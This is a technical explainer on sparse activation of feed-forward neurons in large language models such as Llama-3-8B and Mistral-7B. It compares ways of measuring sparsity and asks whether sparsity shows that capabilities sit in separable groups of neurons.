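# Sparse activation of neurons in large language models, and whether it helps locate capabilities

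## What is a neuron in a language model, and when is it active?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one fragment at a time. Most of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are in feed-forward layers, each made up of thousands of small units called neurons. For any one fragment of text, most neurons contribute very little to the result. This pattern is called sparse activation. Engineers care about it because a computer can skip contributions that are nearly zero. It has also encouraged the bolder idea that some neurons might be for writing code and others for translating, so that the model could be divided into parts by capability.

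Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued for that idea in *Configurable Foundation Models*, with experiments on two openly available models, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. They reported that both models activate sparsely, that neurons specialise, and that different capabilities draw on distinct sets of neurons. The first finding may or may not support the other two, depending on how "neuron", "activity" and "capability" are defined, and the literature uses all three words loosely.

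### Tokens, layers and the hidden state

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A Llama 3 token covers about four characters of English, according to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each token becomes a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total is called the token's hidden state (many papers say "residual stream"), and after the last layer the model turns it into probabilities for the next token.

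Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token to another, for example from a noun to a pronoun that refers to it. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately. Xiao and colleagues analyzed only the feed-forward part because earlier work treats it as a store of knowledge, in which a pattern in the hidden state retrieves a vector to add to that state. Their conclusions therefore don't cover attention, which clearly also contributes to coding and translation.

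### The feed-forward layer, plain and gated

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gives the plain version of the layer, which goes back to the original Transformer design of 2017, as

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

where x is the hidden state (in practice a rescaled copy of it), W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets. Multiplication by W₁ stretches x into a longer vector. The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, sets every negative entry of that vector to zero. W₂ then brings the vector back to the length of the hidden state.

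Llama and Mistral use a gated version, SwiGLU, which drops the offsets and has three matrices instead of two:

FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂, with Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The model projects x twice, through W and through V. It passes the first projection through Swish to make a gate, then multiplies the gate by the second projection entry by entry (the symbol ⊗). Swish is a smoothed ReLU. It returns nearly z for large positive z and nearly 0 for large negative z, but it returns exactly 0 only at z = 0. For example, ReLU turns both −3 and −10 into 0, while Swish turns them into about −0.14 and −0.0005.

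The gate became popular because it made models more accurate. Shazeer trained versions of T5, an earlier Google language model, that differed only in this layer. He cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 in the gated versions so that the third matrix would not give them extra parameters. SwiGLU reached a log-perplexity of 1.636 on held-out text, against 1.677 for ReLU (lower is better). He offered no explanation for the result and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with SwiGLU layers and says the theoretical reasons for its success are still poorly understood. So nobody chose the layer to make neurons specialise, and adopting it for accuracy meant losing a clear line between "on" and "off".

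### The output as a sum over neurons

Between the stretching and the shrinking lies an intermediate vector, and a neuron is one coordinate of it together with the weights attached to that coordinate. In a gated layer these are three vectors, each as long as the hidden state. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) calls the gate and input vectors the neuron's "reading weights", since they determine what it responds to; the output vector determines what it adds. Write gᵢ, uᵢ and oᵢ for the gate, input and output weights of neuron i. For a given token the neuron produces a single number, its activation value:

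aᵢ(x) = Swish(x·gᵢ) × (x·uᵢ)

and the whole layer is a sum of such numbers times output weights:

FFN(x) = a₁(x)o₁ + a₂(x)o₂ + … + aₙ(x)oₙ

This rewriting is exact, and it makes it possible to discuss single neurons, because one can delete a neuron's term and see what changes. The activation value can be negative, in which case the neuron pushes the hidden state in the direction opposite to its output weights. The value is close to zero when the gate is nearly shut, or when the gate is open but the other factor is small.

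The size of the activation value is only half of what decides a neuron's effect, as the length of oᵢ matters too. The product of the two, |aᵢ|·‖oᵢ‖, is the neuron's output magnitude, the length of the vector that it adds. Take a toy layer with a hidden state of two numbers, x = (2, 1), and two neurons:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Gate weights g | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Input weights u | (0, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
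| Swish(x·g) | Swish(2) = 1.76 | Swish(1) = 0.73 |
| x·u | 1 | 0.5 |
| Activation value a | 1.76 | 0.37 |
| Output weights o | (0.3, 0.4), length 0.5 | (4, −3), length 5 |
| Vector added, a·o | (0.53, 0.70) | (1.46, −1.10) |
| Output magnitude | 0.88 | 1.83 |

Neuron A has nearly five times the activation value of neuron B but less than half its output magnitude. The layer's output is (1.99, −0.39). Deleting B, the neuron with the lower activation value, would change this output by a vector of length 1.83, compared with 0.88 for deleting A.

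*ReLU² Wins* (2024) widened the definition of activity for this reason. It found that many neurons in LLaMA-2 7B have nonzero activation values but outputs so short that they can be treated as inactive. Xiao and colleagues used both measures. Output magnitude ignores direction, however. Two neurons' long outputs cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a short output may still matter if later layers are sensitive to it.

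A neuron in a plain ReLU layer is active when its activation value is above zero. In a SwiGLU layer, almost every neuron has a nonzero value for almost every token, so activity is a matter of degree and researchers have to choose a threshold. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes activation sparsity as the tendency of a network's internal vectors to contain a large share of "zero or near-zero values" in a pattern that changes with the input. It also notes that this description could apply to several vectors in a gated layer: the input x, the gate, the second projection, and the intermediate vector. Only the entries of the intermediate vector are activation values of neurons in the sense used here.

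### How many neurons there are

The two central models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, have the same dimensions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the 8B model 32 layers, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and 14,336 neurons in each feed-forward layer, for a total of 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 neurons. Each neuron has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights, so together they account for 5.6 billion of the model's roughly 8 billion parameters. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) lists the same three figures for the first release of that model, and a configuration file on Hugging Face lists them for version 0.3. Larger models have many more neurons. The 405B Llama 3 model has 126 layers of 53,248 neurons, or 6.7 million in total.

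Other papers count neurons differently. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) gives these same two models "4096 neurons per layer", which is the length of the hidden state. A coordinate of the hidden state is a running total of contributions from every earlier layer, and it has no gate or output weights of its own. Percentages of "active neurons" are not comparable between studies that count in such different ways.

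### Three other kinds of sparsity

Activation sparsity is different from weight sparsity, which means that many of a network's weights are zero. Pruning sets some weights to zero permanently, removing those connections for every input. Activation sparsity changes from token to token, so a neuron that is negligible on one token may dominate on the next. Llama-3-8B is a dense model, meaning that almost none of its weights are zero, but it can still activate sparsely. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that trains models with mostly zero weights, in the hope that a neuron with few connections will take part in fewer unrelated computations. This is a way to build a more interpretable model, but we can't infer from it how interpretable Llama already is.

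Mixture-of-experts models are sparse by design. Mixtral 8x7B, a relative of Mistral 7B, has eight feed-forward blocks in every layer, and a small router network picks two of them for each token. *Revolutionizing Undergraduate Learning* (2024), a paper on generative AI for university courses, reports that the model uses 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token. Xiao and colleagues count this as activation sparsity, along with the sparsity of single neurons. The difference matters for their argument, though, because engineers divided Mixtral into experts before training, whereas nobody divided Llama this way, and whether training did so is in dispute. Even a deliberate division does not guarantee that each block has a recognisable job, since developers typically tune the router to spread the load evenly, as Gao and colleagues note.

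The third case is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the internal vectors of a finished language model. It takes such a vector h, expands it into a much longer list of features f, and rebuilds h from that list:

f = ReLU(hE + b), ĥ = fD + c

Here E and D are learned matrices and b and c are learned offsets. In the common form, training minimises the distance between ĥ and h plus a penalty on the size of f, which makes nearly all the features zero for any one token. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features of the input, perhaps because the model stores more features than it has neurons (superposition). Researchers use the autoencoder in the hope that each entry of f will stand for one thing. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the zeros in f come from the autoencoder's training penalty, so a token with 50 active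 features may involve thousands of active neurons or very few.

It may be possible to study neurons directly, without sparse autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. "Sparse" here refers to the number of units needed to account for one behaviour, rather than the share of neurons near zero on one token. This sense is much closer to what a claim about capabilities requires.

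### Capabilities, modules and the claims that connect them

In this literature, a capability is defined by a set of labels. Xiao and colleagues took theirs from Infinity-Instruct, a collection of chat prompts tagged with the abilities they require. A prompt counts as positive for a capability if the model needs that capability to answer correctly. For example, a question about selecting the unique elements of a Python list is positive for coding and negative for translation. From thousands of tags, they selected some by hand and grouped them under seven headings: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. "Knowledge" includes law, astronomy and religious studies. They discarded prompts that fell under more than one heading, so the capabilities appear more separate than they would in ordinary chatbot use. Any division of labour within the model may not follow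 these headings.

A module is more than a set of neurons associated with a label. Here, it means a group of neurons with all three properties that Xiao and colleagues use to describe modularity, with examples from brain regions to software engineering. The properties are independence (modules are decoupled from one another), specificity (each mainly performs a certain function) and composability (modules can be combined into a larger system). Xiao and colleagues use the broader term "brick" for anything from a single neuron to an entire model. A group of neurons that is equally active during translation and everything else lacks specificity. If removing a group ruins the model's English along with its French, the group lacks independence.

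To get from sparse activation to modules of this kind, four claims have to hold:

1. For any one token, only a few neurons matter to the output.
2. Largely the same neurons matter throughout a task, from token to token and from prompt to prompt.
3. Those neurons differ from one capability to another.
4. They form groups that one can separate from each other and recombine.

Faster inference needs only sparse activation on each token, which does not show that a capability has its own separable neurons. Suppose every token activated a fresh random fifth of the neurons. Activation would be 80% sparse, but after twenty tokens about 99% of the neurons would have been active at least once, so no subset would belong to the task. The same neurons might instead stay active through a whole coding session because they are active for everything, so their activity would not distinguish coding from other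 tasks. Even if neurons differed between capabilities on average, they might depend on each other so heavily that separating them would break at least one capability.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether few neurons influence the output for each token, whether activation values track capabilities, and whether different capabilities activate different partitions of neurons. They did not test whether the same neurons stay active across a task. In their introduction, they nevertheless describe the sparsity result as a finding that "processing each instruction requires only a small subset of neurons", although their experiment chose which neurons to switch off separately for each token. The second claim on the list extends the result from single tokens to whole instructions, which are many tokens long.

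## How is activation sparsity measured?

To call a model "70% sparse", someone has to apply a rule that divides the neurons into active and inactive ones on each token, and then average the inactive share over tokens and layers. Researchers use several such rules, which can give very different percentages for the same activations. Suppose a layer has ten neurons, with these absolute activation values on one token:

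5, 2, 1.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05

The values add up to 10, and the largest accounts for half of that.

### Counting exact zeros

The simplest measure is the share of neurons whose activation value is exactly zero:

sparsity = (number of neurons with aᵢ = 0) / n

Counting exact zeros suits ReLU layers, which produce many of them. It needs no threshold, and leaving zeros out of a sum does not change the result. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this to save memory during training. It stores only the nonzero values and a map of their positions, which is enough to rebuild the full vector exactly. The method works on some current models, such as Nemotron-H, whose layers use a squared ReLU and have zeros in about 93% of positions.

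Counting zeros gives 0% sparsity in the example, even though the last activation is a hundredth of the first. The same problem arises with SwiGLU models. *Activation Sparsity Opportunities for Compressing General Large Language Models* (2024) reports no natural sparsity in Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B, and Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, found almost no neurons with zero output in Llama-3-8B. The count would give about 0% for these models however widely their activation values vary.

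### Thresholds on activation values and output magnitudes

The obvious repair is to count small values as well as zeros:

sparsity = (number of neurons with |aᵢ| < ε) / n

The example is 40% sparse with ε = 0.25 and 60% sparse with ε = 0.5, and nothing in the layer favours either threshold. The test uses absolute values so that neurons with sizeable negative values are not discarded. *Sparsing Law* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier work on ReLU models tested only whether a value was below ε, which would discard those neurons in a Swish layer.

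Both Luo and colleagues and *ReLU² Wins* use "activation value" to mean only the output of the gate, Swish(x·gᵢ), without the second factor, x·uᵢ. This can differ greatly from the full activation value, which is the product of the two. Suppose the second neuron in the example has a gate output of −0.2 and x·uᵢ = −10, so its full activation value is 2. A threshold of 0.25 on the gate output would class the neuron as inactive, although its full activation value is the second largest in the layer.

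Some researchers tie the threshold to the largest value in the layer, so that it adjusts to the scale of the activations. Szatkowski and colleagues call this rule max-p. It keeps neuron i if

|aᵢ| ≥ p × max |a|

With p = 0.2, the threshold in the example is 1.0, and seven of the ten neurons lie below it, so the layer is 70% sparse. If the largest value doubles from 5 to 10, the threshold rises to 2.0 and the third neuron falls below it. Sparsity rises to 80%, even though no other neuron has changed. Sparsity measured this way therefore depends as much on how far the largest activation exceeds the others as on how small the others are.

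Thresholds on activation values also ignore the output weights. *ReLU² Wins* therefore applies the threshold to output magnitude instead:

sparsity = (number of neurons with |aᵢ|·‖oᵢ‖ < ε) / n

Suppose the output weights have length 0.1 for the neuron with the largest activation value, 20 for the neuron with the smallest, and 1 for the other eight. The first two neurons then have output magnitudes of 0.5 and 1.0. The neuron with the smallest activation value now has the third-largest output magnitude in the layer, and a threshold of 0.25 gives a sparsity of 30% instead of 40%. Output magnitude is closer than activation value to what each neuron contributes, but the threshold ε is still arbitrary.

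### Choosing the threshold by the damage it does

A less arbitrary method is to decide how much error is acceptable and let that fix the threshold. *ReLU² Wins* defines the cumulative error of tail truncation (CETT) for this purpose:

CETT(x) = ‖Σ aᵢoᵢ over the neurons in D‖ / ‖FFN(x)‖, where D contains every neuron with |aᵢ|·‖oᵢ‖ < ε

CETT is the length of the vector that the dropped neurons would together have added, divided by the length of the layer's full output. Given an upper bound on CETT, the procedure tries several quantiles of the neurons' output magnitudes as thresholds and picks the largest one that stays within the bound. In experiments on 1.3-billion-parameter models with four different activation functions, performance was fairly stable up to a CETT of 0.2 and then fell, so *ReLU² Wins* recommends 0.2 as the bound.

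Unlike the simpler thresholds, CETT depends on the direction of the neurons' outputs. Suppose all ten output vectors have length 1 and lie at right angles to each other. Dropping the seven weakest neurons gives a CETT of 0.15, and dropping an eighth would raise it to 0.26, so under a bound of 0.2 the layer is 70% sparse. Suppose instead that the outputs have the same magnitudes but lie on one line, with those of the second and third neurons pointing opposite to the rest. The full output then has length 5 − 2 − 1.2 + 1.8 = 3.6. The seven weakest neurons contribute 1.8 of that, so dropping them gives a CETT of 0.5. Only the four weakest can be dropped under the same bound, which makes the layer 40% sparse.

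Luo and colleagues state that CETT always increases with ε, so a binary search can find the threshold. The formula doesn't guarantee this for a single token, because a newly dropped vector may point against the ones already dropped and shorten their sum. A more serious limitation is that CETT measures error within one layer, and a small error there may have a large effect, or none, on the word the model produces.

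Luo and colleagues therefore choose the bound by its effect on the model's predictions. They use perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Their measure, CETT-PPL-1%, is the sparsity at which perplexity on held-out text is 1% higher than with every neuron active. To find it, they start with a CETT bound of 0.5, drop the neurons that this bound allows in each layer, and compare perplexity with the intact model's. They raise the bound if perplexity rises by less than 1% and lower it otherwise, repeating until the range of possible bounds is very narrow. A 1% rise in perplexity is an increase of about 0.01 in the loss.

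They compared CETT with three alternatives: counting zeros, keeping a fixed number of neurons, and using one threshold for every layer. CETT gave the lowest perplexity at any given sparsity. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, CETT-PPL-1% classed 61% fewer neurons as active than counting zeros did, which shows how much a count of zeros can underestimate sparsity.

The evidence that a 1% rise in perplexity is harmless comes from ten small models, with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. At that tolerance, average scores fell by 0.16 points on commonsense tests and 0.30 on reading comprehension. At a tolerance of 10%, they fell by 0.45 and 3.64 points. The same rise in perplexity may therefore harm some kinds of task much more than others. Luo and colleagues also tried programming and mathematics tests, but models of this size scored no better than chance, so the results don't show whether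 a 1% rise would harm those abilities. They acknowledge that the measure depends on the text used for validation.

### Keeping a fixed number, or a fixed share

The top-k rule keeps the k largest entries and drops the others. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) defines sparsity under this rule as

s = 1 − k/n

Keeping three of the ten neurons gives 70% sparsity, even if all ten activations are equal and the rule discards 70% of their total. The researcher chooses this figure in advance, so we can't learn anything about the model from it until someone tests how well the model works without the other seven neurons.

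Szatkowski and colleagues use a top-p rule instead. For a vector v of length n, they keep the smallest set of entries K whose absolute values add up to at least a share p of the total:

Σ |vᵢ| over K ≥ p × Σ |vᵢ| over all entries, and Sₚ = 1 − |K|/n

With p = 0.9, the values kept in the example must total at least 9. The four largest total only 8.8, so the rule also keeps the fifth, which brings the total to 9.2 and makes sparsity 50%. The number of neurons kept now varies with the token. If all ten activations were equal, nine would have to stay and sparsity would be 10%. Researchers who study sparse autoencoders use a similar measure. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts the features needed to reach 75% or 95% of the total absolute activation, which would be three and six for the ten values here.

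There are also indices that need no cut-off. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) applies two of them, Hoyer sparsity and the Gini index, to a model's last hidden state. Hoyer sparsity compares the sum of the absolute values with the length of the vector:

Hoyer(v) = (√n − ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂) / (√n − 1)

The index is 0 when all entries are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. The example scores 0.63. The index is convenient for comparing two vectors of the same kind, but one can't tell from a score of 0.63 how many neurons could be skipped.

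The table shows how each rule's result changes when the activations change. The CETT row assumes that the output vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

| Rule | Original values | Largest value doubled | All ten doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact zeros | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Below 0.25 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Below 0.2 of the maximum | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| CETT of at most 0.2 | 70% | 80% | 70% |
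| Top-k, k = 3 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 50% | 60% | 50% |

Outliers can therefore distort top-p. If the largest value were 100, the rule would keep only that neuron, and the measured sparsity would be 90%. Szatkowski and colleagues found unusually high sparsity in some layers of Gemma3-27B, a Google model, and suspect that a few enormous activations are the cause. When an activation is that large, the smallest entries can be lost to numerical rounding, so some sparsity appears even at p = 1.

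### Critical sparsity

Top-p still leaves p to be chosen. Szatkowski and colleagues settle this by testing the model over a range of values. For each p they apply the rule in every layer, set the dropped entries to zero, record the average sparsity, and measure accuracy on a set of nine tasks. Critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original performance:

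critical sparsity = the largest Sₚ for which accuracy at p ≥ 0.99 × original accuracy

Suppose a model made of layers like the example scores 70% when intact, so the sparsified model must score at least 69.3%. If it scores 69.5% at p = 0.9, where sparsity is 50%, but 68% at p = 0.8, where sparsity is 70%, its critical sparsity is 50%. A finer search that included p = 0.85, where sparsity is 60%, might raise that figure.

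The same test works with the other rules. Szatkowski and colleagues found that top-k and top-p gave nearly the same trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, while max-p did worse in some settings. They preferred top-p because the same values of p suit models of different sizes, whereas useful values of k vary between models. They regard their results as lower bounds on sparsity, since a method tuned to each layer might remove more activations.

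The 99% threshold applies to raw accuracy, so the test is lenient on tasks where random guessing scores well. On two-option questions, a model that falls from 60% to 59.4% keeps 99% of its accuracy but loses 6% of its margin over chance. Critical sparsity also varies by task, so an average over nine tasks may be too high for a given one.

### Choices that move the figure

Measured sparsity depends on which vector is examined. Szatkowski and colleagues applied the same rule to the input x, the gate, the up-projection (the x·uᵢ values) and the intermediate vector of Llama-3.1-8B, and found critical sparsities from 28% for the gate to 52% for the intermediate vector. Input sparsity doesn't measure how many neurons are inactive, because zeroing an entry of x removes one number from the calculation of every neuron in the layer.

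Many papers measure the gate because computing it takes only about a third of the layer's work, and some of the remaining work can then be skipped. *SGA-Sparse* notes that once the intermediate vector is known, it is too late to skip either of the projections that produced it. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prox* that the gate or the up-projection alone can rank neurons wrongly. The strongest neuron in the example might have a gate of 1 and an up-projection of 5, and the weakest a gate of 2.5 and an up-projection of 0.02. The gate would then rank the weakest neuron above the strongest. The intermediate vector is therefore the better measure when the aim is to find which neurons matter rather than which calculations to skip.

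Liu and colleagues also report an "effective sparsity", which is a share of computation. Their method makes a rough, cheap estimate of the intermediate vector, uses it to pick neurons, and then computes those neurons exactly. If s₁ is the share of input entries that the estimate ignores, s₂ the share of neurons skipped, and α the cost of a rough projection relative to a full one, then

effective sparsity = s₂ − 2α(1 − s₁)/3

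A layer that skips 70% of its neurons has an effective sparsity of only 53% when s₂ = 0.7, s₁ = 0 and α = 0.25.

A threshold can be shared by all layers or set separately for each. Activations differ in scale between layers. *Activation Sparsity Opportunities for Compressing General Large Language Models* finds smaller values in the first few layers, and *ReLU² Wins* finds that average output magnitude grows with depth in LLaMA-2 7B. A single threshold therefore tends to make early layers look sparser. If one layer has the ten values above and the next has the same values doubled, a threshold of 0.25 gives 40% sparsity in the first and 20% in the second, although the values differ only in scale. Separate thresholds remove this effect, but they can conceal real differences. Some methods set each layer's threshold to hit the same target percentage, which makes every layer equally sparse. A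 shared CETT bound or a shared p lets the percentage vary between layers.

The tests described here replace a dropped activation with zero. Replacing it with the neuron's average activation over many tokens can give different results. For example, if the fourth neuron's activation is always between 0.55 and 0.65, with a mean of 0.6, setting it to zero introduces an error of about 0.6 on each token, while setting it to the mean introduces an error of at most 0.05. The neuron may look necessary when the replacement is zero but dispensable when it is the mean, because the neuron adds almost the same vector whatever the input. The choice makes little difference for a neuron whose mean activation is near zero.

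Loss changes whenever the probability of the correct answer changes, while accuracy changes only if the model's choice changes. If dropping neurons lowers the probability of the right option from 0.9 to 0.6 in a two-way choice, accuracy stays the same but the loss on that question rises from 0.11 to 0.51. A limit on accuracy can therefore permit more sparsity than a limit on loss, but it can also permit less if many questions are so finely balanced that a small change in probability changes the model's choice. Long answers are a harder test than multiple choice because the model builds each token on the ones it has already produced. Song and colleagues argue that dropping weak neurons does the most harm in long answers because it disturbs consistency from one token to the next.

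### Small values and dispensable ones

These measures capture two kinds of sparsity. Descriptive sparsity is the share of activations that are small, and functional sparsity is the share that one can remove without harming the model. Zero counts, thresholds and the Hoyer index are descriptive, while critical sparsity and CETT-PPL-1% are functional. CETT with a fixed bound falls in between, because it tests the effect of removing activations on a layer's output but not on the model's output.

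Sparsity can be measured as the share of neurons whose outputs are small, or as the share that can be removed with little change to the layer's output. The two measures agree when the small outputs are exactly zero. Otherwise, either can be high while the other is low. A thousand neurons that each add a vector of length 0.01 in the same direction together add a vector of length 10. That may be most of the layer's output, so removing them could change it substantially even though each contribution is tiny. Two neurons with large outputs that cancel, however, can be removed together without changing the layer's output.

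Liu and colleagues give both descriptive and functional evidence. Their descriptive finding is that the intermediate values in one layer of Qwen3-8B form a sharp peak around zero. As a functional test, they kept only the largest 30% of intermediate values in each layer of several models, and perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of them. The peak plausibly explains this result, as they suggest, but it would not have shown on its own that the small values could be removed with so little effect.

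A descriptive percentage may mean little, as a variant of top-p shows. Szatkowski and colleagues raised the absolute values to a power L before applying the rule. With p = 0.9, the ten-neuron example is 20% sparse for L = 0.5, 50% for L = 1 and 80% for L = 2. Yet when they tried all three powers on Qwen2.5 models over a range of p, the curves of accuracy against sparsity were nearly the same. The power changes the sparsity measured at a given p, but it hardly affects how many neurons the model can lose at a given accuracy.

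Researchers haven't settled how well a neuron's small activation predicts that the model can do without it. Song and colleagues ranked neurons by output magnitude in Llama-3-8B and tested the model on PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physical knowledge. Accuracy fell sharply when they switched off fewer than 20% of the neurons, starting with the weakest. Szatkowski and colleagues found that the closely related Llama-3.1-8B tolerated the loss of about half its neurons on a set of nine tasks that included PIQA. The two groups used different releases of Llama and ranked neurons differently, but neither difference obviously explains such a large gap.

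Song and colleagues conclude that magnitude is the wrong criterion. They estimate a neuron's importance by attribution, multiplying its output by the gradient, which is the rate at which the model's final output F changes with it:

attribution of neuron i = (∂F/∂aᵢ) × aᵢ

By this standard, a neuron with activation 0.3 and gradient 4 scores 1.2, while one with activation 2 and gradient 0.1 scores only 0.2. But attribution uses the gradient to estimate a neuron's effect while the rest of the model stays the same, which is no longer the case when thousands of neurons are switched off at once. When Song and colleagues switched off neurons in the earlier layers of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the scores in later layers changed, sometimes enough to change which neurons ranked lowest. Their method adds a correction for this effect. A neuron that is dispensable while the others are working may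 be needed once they are gone, so functional sparsity is a property of the whole set of neurons removed together.

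## How sparsely do Llama, Mistral and other current models activate?

Xiao and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 can lose 70 to 80% of their feed-forward neurons on any one token with almost no harm. On a stricter test, the figure for a close relative of that Llama model is 52 or 62%, depending on the version, while models with ReLU-type layers exceed 90%. The spread comes partly from real differences between models and partly from the tests.

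### Masking the weakest neurons in Llama and Mistral

Xiao and colleagues drew 1,000 chats at random for each of their seven capabilities and recorded every neuron's activation value and output magnitude on every token. Both measures had a long tail. After normalisation, about 80% of neurons scored below 0.2, and the pattern was similar across layers and in both models. The paper doesn't define the normalisation, but it takes its measure of output magnitude from *ReLU² Wins*, which divided by the largest value. If Xiao and colleagues did the same, about 11,500 of the 14,336 neurons in a Llama layer reach less than a fifth of the strongest neuron's level.

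Small outputs can still add up, so Xiao and colleagues also measured how much the model's loss changes without the weak neurons. For each token and layer, they ranked the neurons by one of the indicators and masked the lowest k%.

Masking up to 70% of neurons by activation value, or up to 80% by output magnitude, barely changed performance on the data from any of the seven capabilities. Masking 70% leaves about 4,300 neurons in each layer, and masking 80% leaves about 2,900.

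The test was generous in some respects. Xiao and colleagues chose which neurons to drop by ranking them, which requires the activation value of every neuron in the layer. They also measured loss on existing text, where mistakes can't build up as they do when the model writes a long answer. The phrase "almost no decline" describes a curve, and they set no numerical limit for it. A 2% rise in perplexity could easily look like no change on a graph of the loss.

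The 70% figure is nevertheless plausible as a statement about loss, since Liu and colleagues found a similar tolerance in other models.

### Why a test of accuracy gives a lower figure

Szatkowski and colleagues measured critical sparsity, the highest sparsity at which a model keeps 99% of its accuracy, in 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1/3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. They used nine tasks, including school science questions, everyday physical reasoning, reading comprehension and trivia, with no worked examples in the prompt. In their appendix, they report a critical sparsity of 51.89% for the intermediate vector of Llama-3.1-8B. They did not test a Mistral model.

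This 52% is not directly comparable with the 80% from Xiao and colleagues. The 52% is for the pretrained model, before the further training that turns it into a chatbot, but Xiao and colleagues used chatbot versions. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B has a critical sparsity of 61.96%. The 80% also depends on output magnitude, whereas Szatkowski and colleagues selected neurons by activation value. The closest comparison is therefore between 62% and 70%.

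The difference between loss and accuracy could account for the remaining eight points. Loss averages over every token in a chat, including many that are easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word. A multiple-choice score may depend on a slight preference for one option over another. The rule for selecting neurons is a less likely cause, since top-k and top-p give nearly the same trade-off. The models (Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) and the texts also differed. Neither group ran the other's test, so nobody has separated these causes.

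An older result lies between the two. *ReLU² Wins* dropped the neurons with the smallest outputs in LLaMA-2 7B and measured accuracy on the tasks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Performance fell by about 1% at 70% sparsity and by more than 5% at 95%. A test of accuracy can therefore give a sparsity figure as high as 70%, at least when neurons are dropped by output magnitude. Song and colleagues' much lower figure for Llama-3-8B remains unexplained.

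### Model size and later training

The table gives the critical sparsity of the intermediate vector for all 13 models, as Szatkowski and colleagues report it, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma3-4B | 59% | 63% |
| Gemma3-12B | 69% | 79% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44% | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50% | 58% |
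| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | 69% |

Larger models generally tolerate more sparsity. The trend is clearest in Gemma 3, where critical sparsity rises with each increase in model size. It is weaker in Llama and irregular in Qwen2.5, where the pretrained 3B model is sparser than the 7B and the 32B. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen models grow unevenly in width and depth. Size alone does not predict sparsity well across families, since the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B is barely sparser than Gemma3-1B.

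Part of the trend might come from the test itself. A larger model usually answers with a wider margin between the right option and the others, so it can absorb more disturbance before its choice changes. But Szatkowski and colleagues also found a change in the activations when they removed nothing. They computed the effective rank, which measures how many independent directions a set of vectors spreads over:

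effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the k-th singular value (roughly, how far the vectors extend in the k-th direction) divided by the sum of all the singular values. The effective rank is 10 for vectors spread evenly over ten directions and 1 for vectors that all lie on one line. Relative to the vectors' number of dimensions, effective rank fell as Gemma and Llama models grew, which suggests that larger models have more redundancy. But redundancy can't fully explain how much sparsity the vectors tolerate, because gate vectors had about the same effective rank as intermediate vectors but tolerated much less sparsity.

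Szatkowski and colleagues expect frontier models to become sparser as they grow, but they are extrapolating from a trend in models with at most 32 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot check this on closed models because they cannot read the activations.

The effect of instruction tuning on sparsity depends on the model family. In Gemma 3 and Llama, tuning raised critical sparsity by up to ten points, except in the smallest models, where it made almost no difference. In Qwen2.5, it lowered critical sparsity in four of the six sizes, and in the 3B model by 11 points. Szatkowski and colleagues describe the differences between pretrained and tuned models as "consistent across all tested architectures", but their own figures for the intermediate vector don't support this. The sparsity of a pretrained model is therefore an unreliable guide to the sparsity of the chatbot built from it.

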